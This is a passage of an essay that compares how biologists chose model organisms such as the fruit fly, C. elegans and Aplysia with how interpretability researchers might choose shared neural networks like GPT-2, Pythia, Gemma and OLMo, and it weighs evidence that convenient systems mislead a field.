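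Exchanging stocks also helped to convince sceptics. Many biologists distrusted gene mapping, and they would have had good reason if it had worked only at Columbia. Flies from different places gave different results because, as *Technology in scientific practice* explains, their chromosomes were full of existing mutations that upset the predicted ratios. Bridges spent about ten years assembling chromosomes from various stocks until the flies behaved as Mendel's theory predicted. The group gave stocks to any qualified researcher who asked, so other laboratories could see mapping work for themselves. But the standard fly was partly an artefact, built to fit the theory, so its clean ratios are weak evidence about how tidy inheritance is in wild flies.

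Morgan's group gave credit to the person who first made an idea work in an experiment, not to the person who thought of it. Hermann Muller, who had ideas quickly but worked slowly, came to believe that Morgan had invented the rule to deny him credit.

The fly's success also doesn't show that any organism would do as well with enough people working on it. Julian Huxley hoped that a small crustacean, *Gammarus*, would become the British *Drosophila*, and some of Morgan's American opponents had similar hopes for a flatworm. Kohler counts both as failures, along with grasshoppers and fungus gnats.

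The fruit fly did succeed as a shared organism, and later researchers inherited many tools for studying it. *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry* describes balancer chromosomes, which keep a mutant line stable for many generations, and a two-part genetic system that turns on a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. Other laboratories have built libraries for silencing genes throughout the genome. *Living collections* estimates that geneticists have produced hundreds of thousands of different kinds of fly from this species and its close relatives. A new fly laboratory can use all of this, but most of it is unavailable to someone who chooses a different insect.

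### Brenner looks for a small animal

Morgan discovered the fly's advantages by accident. Half a century later, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, decided which traits he needed and then looked for an animal that had them.

Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces a letter that Brenner wrote on 5 June 1963 to Max Perutz, the head of his laboratory. Brenner thought biologists had solved nearly all the classical problems of molecular biology, or would within ten years, and he wanted to move on to development and the nervous system. He attributed part of the earlier success to viruses that infect bacteria, which had served as simple model systems. They copied and used their genes in essentially the same way as higher organisms but were much easier to study.

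Brenner wanted something equally simple for the new problems. He suggested ciliates, single-celled organisms covered in tiny hairs, for studying cell division. He thought of amoebo-flagellates, cells that can grow a whip-like tail, for studying how such structures form. In the longer term he hoped to "tame" a small animal to study development, and later still to use insects to study the nervous system. He did not mention worms, and later recalled that he had only just started reading about them at the time.

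By October he had a candidate. His proposal to the Medical Research Council, which funded the laboratory, set out what the organism should be like:

- It should have a short life cycle.
- It should be easy to cultivate.
- It should be small enough to handle in large numbers, like a microbe.
- It should have relatively few cells, so that researchers could trace where each one came from.
- It should be suitable for genetic analysis.

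The proposal named *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long. It lays up to 200 eggs and grows from egg to adult in about four days. It has only about a thousand cells, but these include nerve, muscle and gut cells. Nearly all the worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, so a single worm can found a strain. About one in a thousand is male, and researchers can use these males to cross strains.

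Brenner also considered several single-celled organisms and a slime mould. But he wanted an organism representative of many-celled animals that he could study at several levels at once, from its genes to its anatomy, and most of the alternatives did not allow this. He also wanted the animal to be small enough to fit whole in the viewing window of an electron microscope.

Laboratories today use a different species of worm. In the same month as the proposal, Ellsworth Dougherty, who had worked extensively on these worms, sent Brenner a culture of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which Brenner eventually preferred. *C. elegans* is also a small, fast-growing, self-fertilising worm, so the written criteria gave little reason to choose one species over the other. But once laboratories had built up strains and maps for one of them, newcomers had a strong reason to use it too.

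Seymour Benzer, another molecular biologist who turned to behaviour in the 1960s, settled on the fruit fly in about 1965 after failing with flatworms. The fly was between bacteria and humans in size, number of neurons and generation time, and its genetics were already known in detail. He could begin at once by letting flies run towards a light and sorting them by their response.

Brenner had to spend at least the first five years establishing the worm's genetics. He treated worms with a chemical that causes mutations and looked for offspring that were visibly different. The first mutant strain that bred true was short and "dumpy". By the early 1970s he had over 300 mutations, which let him characterise about a hundred genes and assign them to the worm's six chromosomes. The effort was worthwhile because the worm has so few cells that other researchers could later trace the ancestry of every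 one and map the connections between its neurons.

Brenner's proposal was modest about how widely its findings would apply. He wrote that work on bacteria and viruses had first uncovered the basic processes of genetics, and that "their applicability to the higher forms of life could be tested afterwards". This is close to the argument for choosing an organism by access, but Brenner meant to find out everything about one animal, while Krogh would have switched animals to suit the problem.

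### What sharing made possible

The research on how cells die shows how results can build on one another. Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues (2025), in *From nematode to Nobel*, tell the story as follows:

1. John Sulston watched living worms through a microscope and recorded their cell divisions from the egg to the adult. Combined with a similar record for the reproductive organs, this gave a complete family tree. A hermaphrodite produces 1,090 cells other than eggs and sperm and their precursors, and 131 of them die on schedule, leaving 959.
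2. Edward Hedgecock found mutants in which cells died but their neighbours did not clear away the remains.
3. Ellis and Horvitz caused further mutations in one of these strains and looked for worms in which the remains were missing. They reasoned that in some of them the cells might not have died at all.
4. This search and others like it identified the main genes that control the process. One of them, *ced-9*, prevents cells from dying and resembles a human gene, *BCL2*, which can cause a lymphoma when it is overactive.

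Drugs that inhibit proteins of the BCL2 family now treat some blood cancers. Ellis and Horvitz used Hedgecock's strain as a tool and Sulston's records to identify which cells should have died. They would have had to produce both the strain and the records themselves if they had worked on a worm that nobody else had studied.

Worm researchers also set up institutions for sharing. In 1975 they started a newsletter, *The Worm Breeder's Gazette*, for results not yet ready to publish. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, which collects and distributes strains, opened in 1979 and filled 15 requests in its first year. It now has over 27,000 strains, and its four full-time and two part-time staff fill about 30,000 requests a year. Horvitz's laboratory gave the centre 917 strains, which other researchers have since requested more than 40,000 times. His staff would otherwise have had to handle those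 requests. Many researchers who request strains mainly study other organisms and want to see what a gene does in the worm.

Ambros and colleagues are not neutral, since several won Nobel Prizes for work on the worm, others run the shared resources, and their article argues for continued funding. They also have no comparison group of equally good biologists who worked on many different species over the same period, so they cannot show how much of the success came from sharing. But the cell-death research is good evidence that sharing mattered, because we can see what each group took from the one before.

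### Repertoires

Kohler's history suggests that the fly's biology and the habits of its researchers developed together. Ankeny and Leonelli (2016) generalize this kind of observation in *Repertoires*. They use "repertoire" to mean the skills, behaviour, materials, institutions and ideas that a group has aligned to do a certain kind of research, including the knowledge of how to make these parts work together. The term comes from the performing arts. Jazz musicians, for example, have to know the songs and how to play them with other people, and no two performances are the same.

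Ankeny and Leonelli use the main model organisms as an example. Supporters of these species persuaded colleagues and governments that repeated work on one species would let different branches of biology share knowledge and materials. Ankeny and Leonelli deny that the species were objectively the best biological material. The repertoire that grew up around these organisms included stock centres, databases, the assumption that the species could stand for others, ways to win funding for curiosity-driven research, and the habit of sharing results before publication. These parts depend on one another. Without funding for stock centres, for instance, sharing would take up so much of each laboratory's time that researchers would struggle to keep up.

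Other groups can adopt a repertoire and modify it, which Ankeny and Leonelli compare to buying a franchise. They offer repertoires as an alternative to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's paradigms, which change mainly when theories change. They add that research can do well without a repertoire, and that many original projects begin outside established repertoires or in opposition to them.

Sample (2016) objects in *Silent Performances* that the account still describes science too much from the inside. He compares it with Jasanoff and Kim's work on "sociotechnical imaginaries", the futures that a society hopes science and technology will bring about. The objection is serious for neural networks because companies train most of the large ones and decide which to release, and they have many reasons for those decisions besides the needs of interpretability researchers.

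### Twenty criteria for choosing an organism

Dietrich and colleagues wanted to know what biologists mean when they call an organism convenient. They started from a list of over 160 articles that cite Krogh's principle, added their own interviews and observations in laboratories, and arrived at twenty criteria in five groups.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Access | ease of supply; access to the phenomenon of interest; ethical considerations |
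| Tractability | standardisation; viability and durability; responsiveness to experiment; available methods and techniques; risks to the researcher |
| Resourcing | previous use; fit with existing theories and assumptions; training requirements; databases and other information |
| Economies | institutional support; cost; community support; emotional and cultural attachment |
| Promise | commercial and other applications; potential for comparison with other species; potential for use in medicine; novelty |

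The squid's giant axon rates very highly on responsiveness to experiment. *C. elegans* rates poorly when the experiment is an electrical recording, because most of its cells are small and a tough, pressurised skin keeps electrodes out. Its strengths are resourcing and community support, which Brenner could not have found in any animal that was not yet a model organism. Some criteria are more mundane, such as the cost of housing. In 2019, the University of Michigan charged $0.44 a day to keep a mouse and $17.42 to keep a pig.

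There is no formula for combining the criteria. Dietrich and colleagues find no fixed trade-offs between criteria when choosing an organism, because two that conflict in one project may support each other in another. By contrast, the population biologist Richard Levins argued that a mathematical model has to give up some realism to become more general.

The African clawed frog, *Xenopus*, shows how the best choice of organism can change. In the middle of the twentieth century, embryologists often transplanted tissue between embryos. Salamanders and newts suited this work better because the frog's eggs are small and part of its early embryo has two layers. In the 1960s and 1970s the field turned to genes and biochemistry. These drawbacks then mattered much less than being able to make the frogs breed at any time of year with a hormone injection. Pieter Nieuwkoop, an embryologist who lived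 through the change, accepted that *Xenopus* suited the new work but regretted the shift in the questions his field was asking.

Researchers can sometimes use a shared organism's resources without studying the organism itself. Thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, tolerates salt poorly, so biologists who wanted to know how plants tolerate salt chose salt cress, a close relative that grows in very salty places and has a similarly short life cycle. They expected much of the knowledge about thale cress, and many of the methods, to carry over. This was a gamble because they had to assume the similarity before they could test it, and salt cress had no reference genome until 2013. Plant biologists call such a species a satellite of the model organism. In interpretability, a satellite could be a variant of a well-studied network that has one ability the original lacks.

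### What should the fruit fly of interpretability be?

In their survey of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues want a shared network for much the same reasons that biologists want a shared animal. Researchers could check new explanations against earlier findings and would have a reliable basis for designing experiments. Their example is from mice, where existing hypotheses suggest which proteins to label to make a particular type of neuron visible. They also hope that more rigorous testing would expose "interpretability illusions", explanations that look convincing but are wrong.

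They say that an ideal model organism should meet these criteria, among others:

- It is open source.
- It is easy and cheap to use.
- It represents a broad range of systems and phenomena.
- Other people can repeat its training, using public training data.
- It exists in several versions trained with different random seeds.

A random seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If several networks differ only in their seed and all contain the same circuit, that circuit probably did not arise by chance in one training run.

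Unlike the twenty criteria for organisms, this list includes little about previous use or community support. Both made the fly and the worm so hard to replace, but no one can expect a new network to have them.

Sharkey and colleagues say that the networks researchers have mostly used, such as the modular addition transformer and GPT-2, meet only some of the criteria. The table compares four families of language models. Checkpoints are copies of a network saved at different stages of training.

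| Network | Parameters | Training data | Checkpoints | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) | 124 million | not released | final network only | one |
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | 70 million to 12 billion, with two smaller models added later | public | 154 for each model | ten for each of the five smallest sizes |
| Gemma 2 (Google, 2024) | about 2 billion to 27 billion | not released | final networks only | one for each size |
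| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024–2025) | 1 billion to 32 billion | public | many for each model | one main run for each size |

GPT-2 small has the longest record of use. Researchers have traced its circuits for identifying who receives something in a sentence and for choosing a later year. It is small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI never released the training text, so nobody can repeat the training exactly. A group at Stanford instead trained five networks of the same design, with different seeds, on a public imitation of the data.

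EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed Pythia for studying how language models develop. It trained models of different sizes on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare them directly or follow one through its training. Pythia comes closest to meeting the whole list. It is weakest at representing other systems, because its models are far less capable than current ones and did not receive the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

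Gemma is closer to the systems people use, and it comes with better tools. Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. These features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. Training a sparse autoencoder for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so publishing a full set saves other groups a great deal of work, as Bridges's mapping stocks did. But Google has not released Gemma's training data. It also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models to imitate a larger model's predictions, so outsiders could not repeat the training even if they had the text.

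Another difficulty is that each new generation of a model needs its own tools. To get similar tools for Gemma 3, Google had to train a new set, which it published in December 2025. Fly geneticists, by contrast, have been able to add to the same collection for over a century.

OLMo 2 includes the 13-billion-parameter model from the 2026 experiment on the linguist and the student. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published the family's data, code and checkpoints. The largest OLMo 2 models are much more capable than Pythia, but the family has no set of models that differ only in their random seed.

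Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. Anyone with enough computing power can train extra seeds of an open model or build sparse autoencoders for it, but only Google can release Gemma's training data. This is a reason to weigh public data and a repeatable training process more heavily than existing tools, and it favours Pythia for small experiments and OLMo for larger ones. Gemma is still the practical choice for a project that depends on sparse autoencoders and has little money.

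### How a shared network can mislead a field

Although Sharkey and colleagues propose using model organisms, they warn that researchers who study nothing else may end up with statements about networks that are true but of little immediate use. Many people in the field want to understand the most advanced models well enough to give assurances about their safety. If researchers limit themselves to toy models, or to a few selected tasks in larger ones, they may reward methods that fail in the situations that matter for safety. Sharkey and colleagues cite the modular addition work as an example of research on toy models. They recommend pursuing practical goals alongside the scientific ones.

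They also point out that nearly all research in the field has used one family of image networks and two families of text networks, BERT and GPT. Most of it is on transformers, so researchers often cannot tell which findings are true only of transformers.

Dietrich and colleagues quote the physiologist Warren Burggren, who observed that an animal can become so popular that researchers stop exploring others that would be even better. Each new strain, database or set of sparse autoencoders adds to this problem by giving researchers another reason to stay with a shared organism or model, even when it doesn't suit their questions.

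## The case that convenient preparations misled neuroscience

Some neuroscientists go further than Burggren and argue that convenient animals and experiments have already distorted their field's picture of the brain. They object that researchers study too few species and that the convenient ones are unusual. They also object to the behaviours and conditions studied. An animal that lies still while bars move across a screen may use its brain differently from one that is looking for food, and bringing more species into the laboratory would not change that.

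Either complaint can mean that a conclusion was wrong or only that it left a lot out. The difference matters to anyone who chooses systems because they are easy to access, since other researchers can later extend an incomplete account, but a wrong one leads them to look in the wrong place.

### Few species, and unusual ones

The quick growth and breeding that made the fruit fly and the nematode convenient may also make them unusual. Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, warns that adaptations for a fast life cycle may have changed the animals' cells and molecules in ways that slower species do not share. Laboratories then inbreed the animals and keep them in uniform conditions, which removes the variation that wild animals face.

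Readers may not notice which animal a study used. *Titles and abstracts of scientific reports ignore variation among species* examined 82 articles that the journal *Cell* published between July and September 2014. In 35 of them, neither the title nor the abstract named a species.

Jessica Bolker, whose rule about peculiar animals is stricter than Krogh's, objects to assuming that molecular processes are general across species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bolker distinguishes two uses of laboratory animals. An exemplar represents a whole group, as the zebrafish represents vertebrates in research on embryos. A surrogate stands in for one target, often a human patient, so it has to react to a treatment as the patient would. An animal can be a good exemplar but a poor surrogate. In *Animal Models in Translational Research* (2017), Bolker recommends using a wider range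 of animals, keeping them in more realistic conditions and matching studies more closely to patients, but accepts that this would be costly.

Another response is to make narrower claims about what each animal can model. Mice don't have schizophrenia as people do, but researchers can measure working memory in both species. Georg Striedter, a neuroscientist who published a book on model systems in 2022, calls such intermediate traits endophenotypes. They give researchers a definite trait to compare across species, although how that trait relates to the disease is often uncertain.

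### Grid cells without the rhythm

Research on the hippocampus, a brain region that animals need for navigation, strongly supports the complaint about species. The hippocampus works with grid cells, neurons that fire whenever the animal reaches one of many regularly spaced spots. In a rat on a flat floor, these spots form a hexagonal pattern. A moving rat's hippocampus also shows a continuous rhythm called theta, at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, and some theorists proposed that this rhythm generates the grid.

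In 2011 Michael Yartsev and Nachum Ulanovsky reported that Egyptian fruit bats have grid cells but lack the continuous theta rhythm. The Simons Foundation's *Expanding Neuroscience's Menagerie of Model Animals* (2019) says that this disproved the theory that grid cells depend on the rhythm, and that later research found the same in monkeys. Neurons in the bat hippocampus synchronise, but without a regular rhythm. Synchronisation may therefore be what matters, and theta may be how rodents achieve it.

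The rodent recordings were correct, but theorists mistakenly treated a feature of rodents as a requirement for grid cells. No number of further experiments on rats would have exposed the mistake. According to *Neuroscience has a species problem*, published in The Transmitter by a researcher who records from human brains, theta in people also comes in short bursts. Other researchers first questioned whether the signals were comparable, then gradually accepted the difference, but most theories derived from rodents still assume a sustained rhythm.

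Gily Ginosar, in Ulanovsky's laboratory, also found that in flying bats, the spots where a grid cell fires keep a fixed distance from their neighbours but form no overall lattice. Researchers had expected them to be arranged as regularly as stacked oranges. A model borrowed from physics, which treats the spots like molecules that interact in pairs, produces hexagons in two dimensions and only this local order in three. If the model is right, the rat's hexagons are a special case that appears on flat ground. The finding ruled out some theories of grid cells, but the description of the rat's grid cells remained correct.

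### What only a second animal can show

Laurent, a neuroscientist who has worked on locusts, turtles and cuttlefish, argues in an essay that nobody knows which details a model can leave out until they have understood the phenomenon. The essay's solution is to study many systems and look for what they share. For instance, locusts and pigeons seem to perform the same mathematical operation to detect an approaching object, but a locust does it with a single neuron and a pigeon with a population of them. Anyone who had studied only locusts could have mistaken the single neuron for an essential part of the mechanism.

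Comparisons between species can mislead because laboratories that study different animals usually also use different tasks and instruments, so a difference in results may have nothing to do with the species. Daniel Huber, a neuroscientist in Geneva, tries to avoid this problem by studying mice alongside mouse lemurs, primates that weigh about twice as much as a mouse and are small enough for most of the equipment developed for mice. His early results suggest that the mouse lemur's visual system works like that of other primates despite its small size.

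Some questions never come up when researchers study only the standard laboratory animals. Michael Long at New York University began studying a singing mouse from Costa Rica to find out how it learns its songs. A student then noticed that the mice answer one another, leaving about half a second between songs, compared with about a fifth of a second between speakers in human conversation. When Long's team silenced one region of the motor cortex, the mice kept singing but could no longer coordinate with a partner. Long says that nobody had studied this kind of exchange because ordinary laboratory mice don't take part in it.

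In *The Inverse Krogh Principle*, Clark, Hutchinson and Garland (2022) call for more research that reverses Krogh's order by starting with an animal and looking for problems it suggests. They worry that biologists who always choose the best animal for each question will never study the animals that aren't the best for any question.

Clark's research shows how the two approaches can alternate. He first chose hummingbirds, in Krogh's style, to study how long tails affect flight. While doing so, he noticed that male Anna's hummingbirds have tail feathers that are oddly shaped but neither long nor colourful. Experiments then showed that these feathers make the chirp heard during a male's courtship dive. Clark and colleagues admit that someone who picks the animal first may end up with a question the animal does not suit, and that funders rarely support proposals built around an organism. They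 also accept that some species will always receive far more attention than others.

### Have standard organisms crowded out the rest?

The counts support critics' frequent claim that a few standard species have taken over, but only in some fields, not in biology as a whole.

The widely repeated figure that 75% of research effort in neuroscience goes to a tiny group of species originated in *Is 21st century neuroscience too focussed on the rat/mouse model* (2008). That group includes humans as well as rats and mice. The share for rodents alone is lower and has not risen steadily. *Putting the “Biology” Back into “Neurobiology”* argues for greater diversity, but it reports that rodents accounted for 27% of publications on the nervous system in 1970, 41% in the 1990s and 32% in 2015.

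Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014) found that the proportion of articles on non-model organisms in the journal *Genetics* fell sharply after 1960, to a quarter by 2010. But that quarter accounted for three quarters of the journal's species diversity, and the total number of species had grown since 1960. Researchers had added work on standard organisms while continuing to study a wide range of others.

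In *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017), Peirson and colleagues surveyed far more of the literature, covering 817,239 publications. They found that diversity had increased substantially since 1975, though the increase levelled off in the 1990s. The share of work on model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that a handful of species increasingly dominates biomedical research. They also report that research funded by the US National Institutes of Health may be considerably less diverse than the rest.

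Farris counted papers in a narrower field, American research on the nervous system and behaviour, and found the pattern the critics describe. In 1997, American laboratories published 53 papers on *Drosophila* and 28 on all other insects. In 2017 they published 106 and 16, so *Drosophila*'s share of insect papers rose from 65% to 87%. Fish research shifted towards zebrafish in the same way. The numbers are small, but the trends were statistically significant. The number of papers on other insects and other fish did not decline significantly outside the United States.

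The shift in publications began before the shift in grants, so researchers, reviewers or journal editors seem to have started it, as new genetic tools were arriving for the fly, the worm and the mouse. Funding then added to it. Between 1997 and 2017, the number of US National Science Foundation grants in the field for four genetically tractable species stayed roughly constant, while the number for other animals fell. Farris had expected the agency, whose mission is to support basic research, to keep funding work on a wide range of animals.

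These counts are compatible, because a field can narrow while biology as a whole becomes more diverse. None of them measures how many conclusions are wrong because of narrowing. A hundred papers on a hundred species of fish would raise a diversity index without giving anyone the tools to study one species in depth. Even Ulanovsky thinks standard animals should remain the majority in neuroscience, and wants the others to make up 10 to 15% of the work instead of 1%.

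### Bars and gratings in the visual cortex

The complaint about conditions has its best-known example in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive most of the signals from the eyes. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the visual field. A standard model of these neurons grew out of such experiments. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, lays it out in three steps:

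1. The neuron adds up the light in its patch, counting some areas positively and others negatively.
2. The activity of neighbouring neurons scales the result up or down.
3. A simple curve converts the result into a firing rate.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field set out their doubts at length in a 2005 paper, *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* They described five problems with the evidence:

- Electrodes pick up large and active neurons most easily, and experimenters tend to move on from a neuron that does not respond to their stimuli.
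- The usual stimuli are bars, spots and striped gratings. These would be enough if V1 neurons just added up their inputs, because the response to any picture would then follow from the responses to its parts. But the neurons do not work that way.
- Theories describe the types of cell that these stimuli reveal, with less attention to what an animal needs its vision for.
- A neuron's response also depends on what surrounds its patch and on what other neurons are doing.
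- The standard model predicts responses to natural scenes much less well than responses to simple stimuli.

To estimate how much of V1 was understood, they then multiplied the fraction of neurons that recordings sample by the fraction of those neurons' variation that models explain. They put each at roughly 40%, so about 16% was understood and about 85% was not. The paper gives the understood part as 10 to 20%.

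The estimate combines two rough guesses. It also counts an unrecorded neuron as not understood at all, even if it works like its neighbours. And explained variation is an imperfect measure of understanding, since a large artificial network can predict a neuron's responses even when nobody knows how they arise.

Part of the gap has since closed. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reported in 2025 that small network models explain 71% of the variation in the responses of V1 neurons in mice and monkeys, as much as far larger networks do. This figure is best compared with Olshausen and Field's 40% for recorded neurons, since their 15% is for the whole of V1, though the recordings and methods differ. The small models' first layer contains filters much like those in the standard model, and their second layer combines these filters in a great many ways. The standard model therefore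 seems to fit an early stage of the calculation but to miss much of what the cortex does with that stage's output.

*Illusory Essences*, which is about mistaken simplicity in psychology, notes that some researchers regard V1 neurons' response to isolated edges as a possible quirk of the test. The neurons do not signal edges in any straightforward way in more complicated pictures. In mice, nearly half of V1 cells also change their firing rate depending on whether the animal is running, which nobody could have discovered in an anaesthetised animal. This evidence counts against calling V1 neurons "edge detectors", but not against Hubel and Wiesel's measurements or against filters as one part of a longer explanation.

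### A sea slug's gill

The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a spout through which it expels water. It responds less after repeated gentle touches and more after a shock, so Eric Kandel and his colleagues used the reflex to study learning. The slug has large neurons that experimenters can recognise from one animal to the next, which makes it an excellent preparation for recording from individual cells.

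Kupfermann, Pinsker and colleagues reported in *Central and peripheral control of gill movements in aplysia* that pathways through the abdominal ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, were both necessary and sufficient for the reflex. In the simplest account of these pathways, a group of sensory neurons connected directly to six motor neurons that move the gill, and learning would be a change in the strength of those connections.

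In 1989 Dejan Zecevic and colleagues recorded from the ganglion using dyes whose optical properties change with a neuron's voltage, which let them follow many cells at once. Hundreds of neurons were active during the gill-withdrawal reflex. *Current Practice in Using Voltage Imaging to Record Fast Neuronal Activity*, a review of the technique, reports that about 90% of the neurons active during the reflex were also active during other movements. The reflex therefore does not seem to have a small circuit of its own.

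But a neuron can be active during a movement without helping to produce it, so recording its activity does not show that it contributes, just as reading a network's activations does not show which ones the network uses. The review notes that researchers lacked information about the neurons' connections and chemical signals, so they could not work out the mechanism from the recordings. Researchers have a complete map of the worm's connections, and that has not been enough either. The optical experiments made the simple account doubtful but could not refute it on their own.

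Leonard and Edstrom (2004), in *Parallel processing in an identified neural circuit*, reviewed the evidence on three of its predictions:

| Prediction of the simple account | What Leonard and Edstrom concluded |
|---|---|
| The response is a simple reflex that gets stronger with a stronger touch | The animal produces a variety of action patterns |
| Pathways through the central nervous system are necessary and sufficient | The ganglion is not necessary, and the network of nerves outside it can produce these patterns |
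| Activity in six identified motor neurons is enough to explain the response | The role of any one of these neurons varies |

They declared that the model "stands rejected". They also said that no one had shown a causal connection, or even a correlation, between changes at the identified synapses and what the animal learned. That second judgement is more disputed, because Kandel's colleagues had already reported that these synapses grew stronger as the response became conditioned in a simplified preparation of the siphon.

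The direct connections exist and change with experience, and Farris counts the work on *Aplysia* among the research that uncovered universal properties of learning and memory. But showing how synapses change doesn't show that a handful of them accounts for the behaviour, and if Leonard and Edstrom are right, that second claim was wrong. They acknowledge that the simple account made predictions clear enough to be proved wrong. The slug's accessible neurons helped researchers test those predictions.

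### Should behaviour come first?

In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues argued more generally, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that new tools for recording neurons and switching them on and off had encouraged researchers to treat behaviour as an afterthought. If a behaviour disappears when some neurons are turned off, this shows that the neurons matter to it, but not what the behaviour consists of or what problem it solves for the animal. A researcher who has not worked that out may not know what the neurons are supposed to be computing. They recommended analysing the behaviour carefully before looking for its mechanism.

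One of their examples is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. In reaching experiments, patients could move as fast and as accurately as healthy people, but needed more attempts to produce the required number of fast movements. This suggested that the disease affects how readily the brain puts effort into speed, rather than, as one might guess, the ability to move fast without losing accuracy. The experiments required no recordings from neurons, but a researcher who knows the result will look for a different signal in the brain.

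Speaking of Research's *Understanding the animal, not just its parts* (2017) agrees that too many neuroscientists add behaviour as an afterthought, but says that whether they need to study it depends on their question. Someone developing a recording technique or studying the physiology of neurons may not need to. Hodgkin and Huxley could explain the spike without a theory of how squid escape because they wanted to know how a membrane works, which did not depend on what the squid was doing. Krakauer's argument is strongest when researchers claim to have explained a behaviour.

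Ulanovsky and others also conclude that experiments should be more natural. One example involves place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations. When a rat is in a box about a metre wide, a place cell typically fires over an area about 10 centimetres across. Fruit bats fly several kilometres to find food, and Ulanovsky calculated that covering their range with areas of that size would take a quadrillion neurons, but the relevant part of a bat's hippocampus has about 150,000. When his group flew bats through a kilometre-long tunnel, early results suggested areas of around 30 metres. A single cell could fire in ten or more places, and the area could be half a metre long in one place and 20 metres long in another. Ulanovsky knew of no model that could explain this.

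The small box had hidden this variety, though the rat recordings were not false. But a kilometre-long tunnel is not a natural habitat either, and the current dispute is about how much richer environments help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nemati's 2026 objection that a richer environment does not automatically make laboratory animals more like wild ones. Researchers have to standardise the new environment and its equipment too, which determines the behaviours the animals can show. Generations of laboratory breeding may also have changed the animals in ways nobody has identified.

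Nemati's objection is a good reason not to treat "naturalistic" as a guarantee. It is a weaker reason to keep using small boxes, since they also restrict behaviour, usually more severely. A sensible test is to change one condition that the animal meets in the wild, as the tunnel experiment did with distance, and see whether the old result still holds.

### Who received the drink

Interpretability has its own version of the gill-withdrawal reflex, a narrow behaviour with an appealing circuit. In 2022 Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model answers "Mary", the indirect object.

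They chose this task because it is a meaningful piece of English with a simple method behind it: find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and give the other. It is also convenient to score, as each sentence has one right name and one tempting wrong one. The circuit they found uses 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
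2. Others pass this on to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. A third group attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

When the experimenters replaced the other heads' activations with averages, the circuit still produced 87% of the usual difference between the two names' scores. A few heads worked against the right answer. When the experimenters disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads that had contributed little before partly compensated. Similarly, other nerves can move the sea slug's gill when the ganglion is gone. A part may therefore contribute to a behavior even if removing it changes little.

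Sharkey and colleagues raise the criticism that research of this kind is "streetlight interpretability". The phrase refers to a joke about a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers who choose a behaviour because it has a simple method should expect to find simple methods. They learn little from succeeding about sarcasm, or about any other behaviour for which nobody can write down a method in advance.

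Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network, which is to know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The 2022 circuit explains how GPT-2 small handles a family of similar sentences, which is far from arbitrary inputs. Sharkey and colleagues also note that individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. The circuit's 26 heads therefore probably do other jobs in other texts, much as most of the slug's neurons took part in more than one movement.

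Wang and colleagues did make a prediction that went slightly beyond their original sentences. If the network rules out a name because it appears twice, mentioning Mary a second time should confuse it. When they added a second mention, the share of sentences in which the network preferred the wrong name rose from under 1% to about 23%. The network's success on the original sentences gave little reason to expect this. The streetlight criticism is right about how researchers chose the task, but their finding was real. They also acknowledged that their tests pointed to remaining gaps, so the study is better evidence of incompleteness than of error.

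### About a quarter of the prompts

If researchers are choosing tasks they already understand, one remedy is a method that can start from any prompt. In 2025, Anthropic described such a method and applied it to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is far more capable than GPT-2. Its researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using millions of features, similar to those that sparse autoencoders find. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, and checked parts of it by changing those features in the original model.

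The researchers also studied rhyme. When they asked the model to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When they suppressed those features, it wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The model had picked a rhyme in advance and written towards it. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line, so the method showed them something they were not looking for.

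They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate, since they chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, and the figure could be lower for an ordinary sample of user prompts. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing, and the published examples came from the successes. The second network also left some of the original calculation unexplained, which the graphs represent as errors.

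Like Olshausen and Field's 10 to 20%, the quarter comes from researchers who tried to estimate how much their field's successes left out, although they had every reason to present those successes. Wang and colleagues had no comparable number because they studied only one task, and their method worked on it. A project that begins with a list of behaviours and reports how many it failed to explain gives readers a much better idea of how widely its methods apply.

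### Errors and omissions

The clearest errors in these cases came from claims about what was necessary or sufficient. Grid cells do not need a continuous theta rhythm, and on Leonard and Edstrom's reading, a few direct connections are not enough to explain the slug's reflex. Physiologists made a similar error when they took the energy used by the squid axon's spike as a guide to other animals. The evidence from V1 and from place cells in small boxes mostly shows omissions, as do the two studies of language models. But anyone who took the 26 heads to be GPT-2's general method for working out who receives what would be making the slug researchers' mistake.

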